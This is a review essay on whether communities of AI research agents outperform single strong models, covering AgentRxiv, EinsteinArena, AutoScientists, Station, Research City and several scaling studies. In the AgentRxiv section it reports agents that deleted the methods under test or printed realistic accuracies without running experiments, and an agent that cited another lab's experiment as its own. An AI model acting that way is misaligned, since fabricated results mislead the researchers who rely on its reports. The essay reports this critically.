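*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) documents this difficulty in practice. More attempts produced right answers to more problems, but for some problems fewer than 1% of the attempts were right. Choosing the most common answer, as is often done in place of using a checker, misses these rare right answers. *Mining or Synthesis* (2026) gives a general formula for the errors a checker lets through. If a fraction α of answers is right, a checker passes a fraction ε of wrong answers, and a fraction ρ of all answers passes, then the share of accepted answers that is wrong is (1 − α)ε/ρ.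 This share grows as a problem gets harder and fewer answers pass. When human experts re-marked accepted answers, they found more false ones among the problems that had taken more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated how often this happened.

Mathematics largely avoids this difficulty because a proof checker accepts almost no wrong proofs. A very small c can therefore be enough, given a great deal of computing.

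### Holding the whole problem in one mind

The physicists Hardwig describes succeeded without any such mind, because each subgroup could give the others something, such as a measurement, that they could use without knowing how to produce it.

Other problems are harder to divide. Bisht and colleagues discuss solid electrolytes, materials that carry ions through a battery. Studying them takes quantum-mechanical calculations, simulations of moving atoms and models of the whole device. Suppose a material conducts ions much worse in the laboratory than in simulation. An agent whose only job is to screen materials will reject it. But the simulation may have left something out, such as resistance at the boundaries between crystal grains, in which case its other predictions are suspect too. Somebody has to know enough about both the simulation and the experiment to notice this.

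Bisht and colleagues propose to remedy this with a shared record that many agents could update at once. It would hold a network of hypotheses, each with a probability that changes as results come in, and an unexpected result could add a new hypothesis. They regard building it as a serious research problem. Existing shared memories help agents keep track of a long project, but do not by themselves make anyone revise a belief.

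This argument is strongest against systems that are narrow by design, such as DENDRAL, which could not have read a paper on battery failure. A copy of a general model assigned the role of chemist can also read the physicist's notes, up to the amount of text it can take in at once. A single mind is also not always better when a problem is hard to divide. In Alexander and colleagues' simulation with random values, working alone had no advantage over sharing.

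### Many weak minds and one strong one

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, distinguished a mind that is only faster than a human one from a mind that is better in kind. Vinge imagined speeding up a dog's mind enormously and asked whether a thousand years of canine experience would ever yield a human insight. Presumably it would not, and a thousand dogs would do no better. The example is persuasive because a dog has no chance of having such an insight, so it repeats the missing-ability argument and does not show what happens when the weaker minds sometimes succeed.

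In that case, more attempts can make up for lower average quality, within limits. Suppose, as a simple model, that the quality of a system's attempts follows a bell curve. The best of 100 attempts will then be about 2.5 standard deviations above the system's average, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. If a stronger system's typical attempt is two standard deviations above the weaker system's average, 100 attempts by the weaker system are enough to beat it. If the gap is five standard deviations, a million attempts usually fall just short. Each further gain requires many times more attempts, and all of this assumes that somebody can pick out the best one.

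That assumption holds least well for weak systems. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied models that write programs repeatedly until one passes a set of tests, which can miss some errors. Weaker models wrote fewer correct programs, and their incorrect programs also passed the tests more often. Stroebl and colleagues concluded that no number of attempts would let a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

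The evidence from people is mostly anecdotal. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that human groups gain problem-solving power inefficiently as they grow, and cites a chess match that Garry Kasparov won against "The World", a large internet team. But The World chose its moves by vote, which favours the move most players like over one that only the best player has found. Yudkowsky also notes that the mathematician John von Neumann was far more than twice as productive as an average person without having a brain twice the size. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* argues in response that people habitually credit lone geniuses with progress that many researchers made, and questions whether the returns on extra researchers are so poor. Yudkowsky expects machines to combine their efforts more efficiently than people do, so communities of agents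 might do better even if he is right about human groups.

### Errors along a chain

Research takes many steps, and one mistake can spoil everything after it. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 20 steps is right only 36% of the time (0.95^20), and a chain of 100 steps less than 1% of the time. If checks catch and repair four errors in five, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chain of 20 steps is right 82% of the time (0.99^20).

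The same arithmetic applies to one agent working through the same steps, so long chains are not a problem specific to communities. A community adds handovers, at which agents can misunderstand one another, but it can also add checks.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied an extreme form of checking to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading language models of the time, working alone, seldom solved it with more than five or six disks.

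Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, which was given only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position. For each move, they kept sampling answers until one led every other by three votes. If an agent is right with probability p and the wrong votes all go to one alternative, the correct answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). If p is 0.999, requiring a three-vote lead raises the chance of a million correct moves in a row from effectively zero to about 99.9%. The actual system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

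Voting worked because the errors were close to independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times. The researchers also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

Meyerson and colleagues call the result a "multi-agent advantage", but one program could have made all the calls to the model in turn. The advantage over a single agent came from dividing the task into tiny steps and voting on each. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, as they acknowledge, and they chose it to test whether agents can carry out a known plan. Voting requires the right answer to be more common than any wrong one. That is a reasonable assumption for moving a disk, but a vote would usually discard an insight that occurs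 once in a thousand attempts. They also supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and leave open how a system could find a good division for itself.

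## How agent communities work and what they have produced

Most people who build agent communities let the agents decide more of how to divide the work than Meyerson and colleagues did. The builders supply a place to keep results, rules for judging them or a budget to compete for. Such a community might do well because its members share results, its rules select the better work, its agents persist with questions they would otherwise drop, or it simply uses more computing than its rivals. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to change one factor and hold the others fixed, and few published experiments do this.

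### Passing on results

The simplest arrangement is a set of laboratories that read one another's papers. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built a server for this, modelled on the websites where human scientists post papers before review. Each laboratory is a pipeline of agents with titles such as postdoc and professor. The agents read the literature, plan an experiment, write and run the code, and upload a report. The server has no reviewers. When a laboratory searches the server, it gets the reports closest in meaning to its query.

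The laboratories' only task was to find reasoning and prompting techniques that would help GPT-4o mini solve more of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With no special technique, GPT-4o mini solved 70.2%. Over 40 papers, a laboratory found a technique that raised this to 78.2%. The headline gain of 11.4% is this 8-point increase as a share of the plain model's 70.2%, not a comparison between ways of organising research.

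A more useful comparison is with a laboratory that could read outside literature but none of the agents' reports. It stalled just below 74% after about ten papers, so somewhat more than half of the 8 points seem to depend on reading earlier reports. But this experiment had only one laboratory, which worked through 40 projects in a row and read its own reports, so it shows the value of memory, which a single system can also have.

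Schmidgall and Moor then ran three laboratories at once, each able to read the others' papers immediately. Their best technique reached 79.8%. They reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the lone laboratory had needed 23. However, the three laboratories wrote 120 papers and cost about $280, while the lone laboratory wrote 40 and cost $92, so extra computing could explain much of the gain. Averages give a fairer comparison. The three sharing laboratories averaged 78.7%, and three more that each worked alone averaged 77.4%, a difference of six or seven problems out of 500.

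All these scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of many techniques tried on the same 500 problems, and the best result will be partly due to luck. The lone laboratory's best technique, which combines several attempts at a problem using the model's confidence in them, did help on other tests. But across five models it raised the average score on MATH-500 only from 82.3% to 83.3%, and the average on a set of graduate-level science questions fell slightly.

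Some of the reports also contained invented results. When code failed, the repair step sometimes deleted the method under test and left a placeholder, or added lines that printed realistic accuracies without running an experiment. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the automatic scoring of finished papers favoured impressive numbers. They checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy, including the figures above. The agents did not do this checking themselves.

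EinsteinArena, an open website for agents, largely avoids this difficulty by taking only problems that a program can score. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe the site in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*. Each mathematical problem has a public scoring program, a leaderboard and a forum. Anyone's agent can download the best solutions, try to improve them and discuss what failed. The site opened in March 2026, and by May agents had set new records on 11 of its 15 problems.

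One of these is the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The exact number is unknown, and for about 40 years the best known arrangement had 582 spheres. A mathematician then found one with 592, and AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves programs by trial and selection, later found one with 593. A score that recorded only whether an arrangement of 594 works would give agents little guidance, so the scoring program adds up the remaining overlaps. An arrangement that almost works then scores better than one that is far off.

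An agent called CHRONOS first made small reductions in the overlap. Another, Gradient, found a very different arrangement with a total overlap of 0.156, which several agents refined. A third, alpha_omega_agents, moved to another arrangement with an overlap of 0.0119. KawaiiCorgi started from that public solution and switched to a smoother measure of error, which almost eliminated the overlaps. Many of the numbers describing the angles between spheres were then very close to whole numbers, so KawaiiCorgi rounded them, which gave an exactly valid arrangement.

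No agent had to find the whole solution, because the score made partial progress visible and the website preserved it. This is good evidence that agents can build on one another's work, and the result beats the best that human mathematicians had published. The evidence that the agents needed to share is weaker, because Bianchi and colleagues did not run the same agents in isolation or report how much computing the records took. It is also unclear how much people steered the agents, because operators do not have to identify themselves.

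Ten of the eleven extra spheres came later, when Bianchi and colleagues had agents extend the arrangement of 594, eventually to 604. The researchers also had to switch the scoring program to 80-digit precision, because ordinary computer arithmetic was too coarse to tell a valid arrangement from one that was very nearly valid.

### Reviewing work and avoiding repetition

Most scientific questions have no scoring program, so a community needs another way to decide which results to build on. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2025) describes ASCollab, a community that uses peer review. Its 16 agents all run on GPT-4o but differ in their assigned expertise and in their instructions about how to work, such as whether to explore or refine and whether to collaborate.

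The agents studied genetic and clinical data on three cancers. Their only instruction was to find something new, well supported and important. In each of 40 rounds, every agent led one project and wrote a paper. Agents could look up possible collaborators in a register and search an archive of accepted papers.

After each round, two agents with relevant expertise reviewed each paper without knowing who had written it. They could read its code but not run it. Another agent then ranked papers on similar topics against one another. The top half entered the archive, and their authors gained reputation when later papers cited them.

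For comparison, Liu and colleagues gave 16 isolated agents the same computing budget but no register or archive, so each could build only on its own work. An expert rated the community's 25 highest-ranked findings above the isolated agents' top 25 for novelty and quality. Almost half of the isolated agents' findings overlapped heavily, while the community's top 25 contained no duplicates.

The most likely cause of this result is sharing, because an agent that can see what others have published can work on something else. Extra computing cannot explain the result, because the budgets were equal, and neither can picking the best papers at the end, because both sets of 25 came from the same kind of ranking. Duplicates may also account for some of the difference in quality, since Liu and colleagues had to filter them out to get 25 distinct findings from the isolated agents, which presumably meant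 going further down the ranking.

The ranking agent also gave higher scores to papers with collaborators than to papers by one agent. This is hard to interpret because the agents chose when to collaborate and may have done so on their better ideas.

The findings are still hypotheses, and the ratings are one person's judgement. A few of the findings have some outside support. For example, the agents proposed the gene SLC5A2 as a target for treating pancreatic cancer, and in July 2025 a human group independently reported a link between the gene and the disease. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so it did not include that report.

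*HypoEvolve* (2026) gives a cleaner test of selection. Its agents look for new uses for existing drugs, and the system uses some of their hypotheses as parents for the next generation. Choosing parents by their scores raised both the average and the lowest quality of the hypotheses. The number of hypotheses and the kinds of scientific operation were held fixed, so the gain came from selection alone. However, the two measures of quality use existing biological evidence about each drug's target, so they are of little use for judging ideas that would overturn that evidence.

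### A team against a single agent

The studies so far compare agent communities to isolated agents or to earlier records. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) also compares a community to a single agent that can run the same number of experiments.

The team normally has nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and no planner. The agents first discuss the task on a forum and form smaller teams around different ideas. Three analysts study past results and propose experiments, and the other six agents run them. All nine can see the best program so far, a log of every experiment and lists of dead ends, and they can criticise a proposal before it is run. If an apparent improvement is small enough to be due to chance, an agent repeats the experiment before the change is accepted. When progress stalls, the agents return to the forum and may reorganise.

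The comparison system is Autoresearch, in which one agent repeatedly changes a program and keeps the changes that help. In one task, both systems tried to improve a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. The score is the average number of bits the trained model uses to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Both systems started at 0.998. The table gives the best scores in that study, mostly after 50 experiments.

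| Arrangement | Best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Full team of nine agents | 0.9777 |
| One agent (Autoresearch) | 0.9790 |
| Team whose members cannot comment on one another's work | 0.9814 |
| Team without analysts | 0.9817 |
| Team with fixed groups chosen in advance | 0.9833 |
| Six agents that share nothing | 0.9833 |

The full team did much better than the six isolated agents, but one agent working alone closed about three-quarters of that gap. The six had to split the 50 experiments, and five of them used one of their first two to discover the same improvement, while the single agent could build on all 50. A community can therefore look much better when compared with isolated agents than when compared with one agent that keeps its results. Every incomplete version of the team did worse than the single agent, so merely having several agents was no advantage here.

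The team's remaining lead over the single agent is 0.0013, slightly less than the margin of about 0.0014 that Gao and colleagues use when they compare versions of the team. That margin is twice the standard deviation between runs. A longer run by the single agent reached 0.9773, level with the team.

The team did save experiments, reaching about 0.978 after 34 while the single agent needed 65. But its members also generated a lot of text in discussion, so the two had equal experiment budgets while the team used more computing overall. This trade is worthwhile only when each experiment takes a lot of resources.

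In another test, the team and the single agent both continued from the team's best program. The team made seven accepted changes in 93 experiments and the single agent made none in 100, although one of the seven only recalibrated the starting score. The team's first improvement was an idea that the single agent never proposed.

The best-replicated advantage of a team over a single agent comes from a task in protein science. Gao and colleagues gave each of them Kermut, an existing program that predicts the effects of mutations, and ran each three times. The team's predictions had an average correlation of 0.838 with the measured effects, against 0.809 for the single agent, and even the team's worst run beat the single agent's best. All three team runs found a way of transforming the data that no single-agent run found, which supports the optimists' claim that a group considers a wider range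 of ideas. The team's best version of Kermut also worked beyond the dataset on which the agents had developed it, raising the average correlation across 217 datasets from 0.657 to 0.700.

The evidence comparing agents with people is broader but less exact. On 24 biomedical prediction tasks, the team's average rank on public leaderboards of human entries was the 74th percentile, and the single agent's was the 66th. Most of the team's advantage came from drug discovery. On protein engineering, the two tied at about the 97th percentile.

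More agents did not reliably help. Gao and colleagues tried teams of different sizes on the language-model task, on predicting which drugs block a potassium channel in the heart, and on a version of the protein task with no starting program.

| Number of agents | Language-model score (lower is better) | Heart-channel prediction (higher is better) | Protein prediction (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
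| 2 | 0.9777 | 0.780 | 0.874 |
| 4 | 0.9778 | 0.803 | 0.835 |
| 9 | 0.9777 | 0.867 | 0.670 |
| 14 | 0.9821 | 0.843 | 0.506 |

On the language-model task, one analyst and one experimenter did as well as nine agents. On the protein task, that pair did much better than nine agents. Fourteen agents did worse than the single agent, which scored 0.593. Larger teams could still finish sooner if their agents worked in parallel.

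These are mostly single runs, so each is weak evidence on its own. On the heart-channel task, for example, the full team scored 0.867 in the run shown here but averaged 0.853 over three runs. Agents that shared nothing also scored 0.853.

### Persisting with a question

In all these tasks, agents learn immediately whether a change has improved a score. Much research offers no such signal, and agents may then favour whatever is easiest to measure. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes an attempt to counter this in Station, an environment where agents choose their own lines of research.

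Station has six agents: three run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. They take turns in a text-based world divided into rooms. In one room they instruct a coding assistant, which runs their experiments. In others they exchange messages or publish papers in an internal archive, where a reviewer agent decides what to accept. New agents can't see the others' work for their first 20 turns, which gives different approaches time to develop. An agent can stay for at most 150 turns, but a successor with the same base model can inherit its private notes.

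Du and Chung added two rules to keep agents on difficult questions. Under the first, the GPT-5.5 agent becomes the Supervisor once it has published a paper. Every other established agent must send it a research proposal and then stay with that line of research for at least 60 turns. The Supervisor rejects almost all requests to switch, but may not suggest topics or run experiments. The second rule, Meta Reflection, makes each agent stop every 50 turns and assess its work as an outside human expert would. GPT-5.5 writes these assessments for all the agents, whichever model they normally use.

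Du and Chung tested Station by withholding findings that people had already made. They used three papers selected for oral presentation at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The first is about whether a program that learned to solve box-pushing puzzles makes internal plans. The second is about whether a language model's outputs share a simple structure, so that its responses to some texts can be used to predict its responses to others. The third is about how recurrent neural networks, which process information step by step, retain information from earlier steps.

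The agents received the questions and the experimental materials, but not the papers, and had no internet access. Du and Chung had split each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts. A part counted as recovered only if the final report stated it and gave evidence for it. GPT-5.5 marked the reports, and it agreed with one of the puzzle paper's authors on 64 of 66 sampled judgements.

The two systems compared with Station were more centralised. In Codex Multiagent-v2, an OpenAI system, one agent delegates work to others. In AI Scientist-v2, a central controller searches a branching set of possible experiments. Du and Chung ran AI Scientist-v2 separately with each of Station's three base models, so the table gives a range for it.

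| Withheld findings recovered | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a puzzle-solving program | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure in language-model outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Extra computing probably doesn't explain Station's better results. The rivals ran experiments for at least as long as Station did on average. Station also did nearly as well when Du and Chung stopped it after 100 of its 300 turns, recovering 61.2%. By then it had generated less text than AI Scientist-v2 and roughly as much as Codex Multiagent-v2.

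Persistence explains part of the result. When Du and Chung removed both the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, recovery on the puzzle task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the average number of turns agents spent on each project fell from 67 to 55.5. The loss was especially large for findings that required agents to build on their earlier discoveries. Because the test removed both rules together, it cannot show which mattered more.

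Even without the two rules, Station recovered three times as much on this task as the best rival, so the rules account for only about a third of its lead. The archive, the mixture of base models and the general workflow could all have contributed, and Du and Chung do not credit decentralisation in particular. They also did not test a single agent with Station's tools and budget, so the result does not show whether a community beats one strong system.

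The agents might have remembered some findings from training, since the puzzle paper appeared in April 2025 and some of the models were trained on more recent data. But the rivals used the same models or a closely related one and recovered little, and the models didn't produce most of the findings when asked directly.

Most of what the agents missed was deeper explanation. In the puzzle study, they found that the program represented future moves, but not that it planned forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets at the same time. They recovered most of the structure in language-model outputs but only 18.5% of the findings about how to use it. With recurrent networks, the human researchers had wanted to explain how the networks forget, but the agents often tried to improve memory performance instead, which gave them a number to improve. They recovered 7.4% of the findings about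 sudden forgetting.

The agents also chose their questions poorly. One of the puzzle paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5. The author thought most of them focused on details that would reveal little about the main question.

These tests cannot show agents overtaking human researchers, because agents get no credit for anything the original papers lack. Du and Chung therefore ran Station on two more topics with no paper to match. One was subliminal learning, in which a language model passes a trait, such as a liking for cats, to another model through training data made up only of numbers. The agents found that the trait transferred best when the trainable part of the receiving model was neither very small nor very large. A human group independently reported the same pattern, but later work found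 that it disappears with suitable training settings and enough data.

The agents also found that restricting training to the model's early layers restored the trait where the transfer had failed. This finding appears to be new. Du and Chung repeated the experiment with five animals and confirmed the effect for each. For owls, the share of answers naming the animal rose from about 1% to 24%.

### Competing for computing

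In Research City, agents also have to win the computing resources they need. A human "mayor" opens a call for proposals with a topic, budget and time limit, and decides which laboratories to invite. Each lead agent in those laboratories must either write a proposal or explain why the work is not worth doing.

Three judges then score every proposal independently. One considers whether the method would support the claim, another whether the work is worth the resources it would use, and the third whether the idea is bold enough. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants until the budget runs out. Some lead agents are mavericks or followers, as in Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation. Others are skeptics, who apply for grants to replicate or refute earlier results and never exchange messages with the agents they check. The mayor controls the calls for proposals, the invitations, the judges' instructions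 and the total supply of computing, but doesn't assign tasks.

Asaria and colleagues estimate that about ten thousand agents in the community have worked on a project, but only a few hundred of them can propose research. These agents had submitted about 150 proposals by October 2026, and a few tens had won funding. The boldness judge gave scores about 12 points lower, out of 100, than the other two judges did. Either bold proposals were rare or that judge was too strict.

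The city's main result concerns pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model. The mayor asked for improvements without naming a method. After reading the literature, the laboratories settled on growth, which means building a large model from a smaller one already trained. One laboratory found a small benefit but could not say whether the computation used to train the small model should count against it.

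In response to a later call, another laboratory proposed to rebuild the whole experiment and count that computing in the total. Its grown model had 17% lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, than a model trained from scratch on the same total budget. The laboratory estimated from the rate at which ordinary models improve with more computing that growth reaches the same quality with about 30% less.

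The laboratory ran each version three times. The gap between versions was nearly a hundred times larger than the differences among the ordinary models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A problem common to all the runs, such as an unusually weak comparison model, could still distort the result. The laboratory had rebuilt the training text, and its ordinary model performed quite differently from the first laboratory's. Several laboratories have since tested the claim without exchanging messages, and they disagree. The mayor has opened another call to settle the matter. Nobody outside the project has reviewed the papers.

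Asaria and colleagues suggest that competition helped here, because a planner would have needed to know in advance that the accounting was the problem. That is plausible, but the human mayor also helped steer the work towards this question by reading the laboratories' papers and writing narrower calls in response. Without a matched test against a swarm or a planner, nobody can say whether the result came from sharing, selection by the judges, persistence over several calls or the amount of computing.

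The laboratories were also not entirely separate. In one project, an agent looked through the jobs running on the shared machines, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. In this way, two laboratories can rely on the same experiment without ever exchanging a message, which makes their errors correlated.

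## The view that one strong model matters more than a community

Gao and colleagues gave a team of agents and a single agent the same number of experiments, but the team used extra computing for discussion. People who favour one strong model would ask what the single agent could have done with that computing. They think a capable model already has the expertise of the specialists a community would assemble, keeps all the information about the problem in one place and uses no computing on messages. They would therefore use spare computing to let the model reason for longer or to train a better one.

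### Why one model might be enough

The point about specialists applies to most current teams, whose members share one base model. Xu and colleagues proved that one agent can play all the roles in turn, so these teams have little advantage except speed.

A mathematical argument also favors giving the whole problem to one agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares an agent that has all the material on a question, C, with one that has only a colleague's messages, M. Because the colleague wrote the messages from C, they cannot contain more information about the correct answer, Y, than C does. This is the data processing inequality, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). The first agent could write the same messages itself and apply whatever method the second agent uses to answer from them, so the lowest possible error rate with C is never higher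 than with M.

The argument applies to agents that make the best possible use of their information, and real models fall short of that. A message that gives the factors of 8,051 as 83 and 97 adds no information beyond the number itself, but it saves the reader the work of finding them. The argument also assumes that the team starts with the same material as the single agent, so it does not cover agents that run different experiments or read papers the single agent never opened. Tran and Kiela themselves predict that teams will catch up when a single agent has trouble using its context, the text it can take in at once.

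### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require several facts in succession, such as where the spouse of a film's director was born. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the small pieces of text a model generates as it reasons towards an answer. The single agent could use all its tokens in one call, while each team had to divide them.

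In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, and each agent passes its result to the next. The other teams work on separate parts in parallel, take roles such as fact-finder and skeptic, debate, or answer independently and let a judge choose. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models and two sets of questions.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Best of the five teams |
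|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% |

Tran and Kiela discount the teams' lead at 100 tokens because the models cannot do useful reasoning in so little text. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent has the best average, but its lead over the best team shrinks from 3 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 at 10,000. This is probably because splitting a small budget leaves each team member with too few tokens, while a large budget provides enough for all of them. Research projects have much larger budgets, so the trend suggests near-equal performance there more than a clear win for the single agent. Teams were ahead in some cases. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% alone on the harder questions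 at 5,000 tokens.

With the same 1,000-token limit on the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced roughly twice as much visible reasoning in the sequential team as it did alone, but got fewer answers right.

To test their prediction about context, Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to one of the models, Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead. At 70%, the sequential team was clearly better. Hiding tokens behind a mask symbol had a similar effect, but deleting them did not give the team a lead even at the heaviest level. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it. This last test is the most like reading a large scientific literature, where the difficulty is finding what matters among many intact papers, and it supports teams less than the random replacements do.

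These agents only answered questions from text. They had no tools and ran no experiments, and the answers were short facts that somebody already knew.

### Tasks that require action

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents that had to act, observe the result and adjust. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. "Independent" agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs together without comparing them. "Centralized" teams have a planner that assigns work and checks it. Members of "decentralized" teams debate with one another, and "hybrid" teams have both a planner and direct contact between members. With nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, this came to 260 combinations. (One model was withdrawn before the last two sets.)

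| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team's success rate | Change from single agent, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
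| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%, but this combines a very large gain in finance with a very large loss in Minecraft. In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news and regulatory material, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could assess the effect on its operations. The planner then combined their findings. A single agent had to read the same sources one after another and tended not to examine any of them in depth.

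Making an object in the video game Minecraft may take only three actions: looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the object. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The team spent most of its effort coordinating unnecessary work.

Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, and they gave the single agent more rounds to make up for the teams' parallel work. But their figures for successes per 1,000 tokens imply that the three kinds of team whose members communicated used about three to five times as many tokens in total as the single agent. If so, the results on most of these tasks are worse for teams than they look, because the extra tokens brought almost no benefit. It is also less clear that the gain in finance came from organisation alone.

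### When a single agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is roughly 0.040 − 0.236 × P, where P is the single agent's success rate in standardized units. The effect reaches zero when P is 0.17, slightly above the average, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

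The estimate of 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the true crossing point could be well above or below 45%. Kim and colleagues call this saturation their most robust finding, but the term that represents it, which combines the single agent's success rate with the number of agents, fails the check that accounts for having only six sets of tasks. The term that passes all their checks is the single agent's success rate alone, which mostly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams.

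Results on the software and command-line tasks give the threshold some further support. It predicted correctly for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, though each used only 20 problems. Office tasks were an exception, as decentralized teams did slightly better on average than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

Even if the threshold is about right, it is a weak argument against communities in frontier science. A single agent's success rate on an unsolved problem is usually close to zero, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But room for improvement doesn't guarantee that a team will help. Single agents did about equally well on the financial and command-line tasks, yet teams helped greatly with the financial tasks and almost not at all with the command-line ones.

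The evidence for preferring a better base model is more consistent. Success rose with a model's general ability under every arrangement. In 13 trials of mixed teams, centralized teams that included weaker models scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the strong model. Ríos-García and colleagues also found that the base model mattered much more than the scaffold, though they compared only two similar scaffolds.

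### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralized teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures create in the record of a run, not the increase in wrong answers. Independent agents failed 63% of tasks overall, about 1.2 times the 53% that single agents failed.

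Centralized teams failed 54% of the time, so central checking only brought a team back to about the level of one agent. It did catch some kinds of mistake. Agents working alone left out facts they had already established in roughly 16–25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralized teams. Coordination mistakes, such as misread messages, occurred in about 2% of cases in centralized teams and 12% in hybrid teams, which had more communication channels where misunderstandings could occur.

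The independent teams are also a rather weak example of what separate agents can do. The program combined their outputs without voting or discarding any, so a wrong answer went straight into the result. Agents' work can also be checked without a planner. Station used a reviewer instead and did much better than the centrally directed systems.

### How far these results reach

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, few of which had learned to work in teams. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in June 2025 that attempts to make agents cooperate had not worked very well. OpenAI has since trained some models alongside other agents, giving them tools for sending messages and rewarding them for reaching goals together. Agents trained this way may lose less in communication than the ones Kim and colleagues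 tested, but nobody has published a repeat of their experiment with such agents.

Kim and colleagues also tried no more than nine agents. They found that the number of reasoning rounds grew as 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents, so going from five agents to ten more than triples the rounds. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two models they used to vary team size, did best with seven agents in a centralized team. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar figure for software development, where each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, though token use doesn't measure the quality of the software.

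Such a formula describes agents that talk to one another, so it doesn't apply to thousands that work separately. If each agent works on its own task and files a report, the number of messages grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

### Thousands of agents on one dataset

The best-known example of this arrangement is the project described in OpenAI's October 2026 *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*, with PerturbAI, a biotechnology company, and Scripps Research. The data recorded how millions of mouse brain cells changed when researchers disrupted particular genes. Each agent took one gene, examined how the cells responded and searched the literature for an explanation. The researchers then combined the reports into a "reasoning atlas" that links genes, cell changes and earlier studies.

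EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that the 1,946 agents used GPT-Rosalind, a model OpenAI built for the life sciences. One lead concerned DCTN1, a gene involved in a rare disease that resembles Parkinson's. Disrupting the gene increased the activity of genes that produce cholesterol, which the agents connected with earlier research on faulty cholesterol transport inside cells.

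The project also compared the many agents with a single agent. At the largest workload, the single agent cited 11 references and the many agents cited more than 700, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*. Biologists read 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written them. They preferred the many agents' version in 75% of judgements and the single agent's in 16.7%, and called the rest ties, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026).

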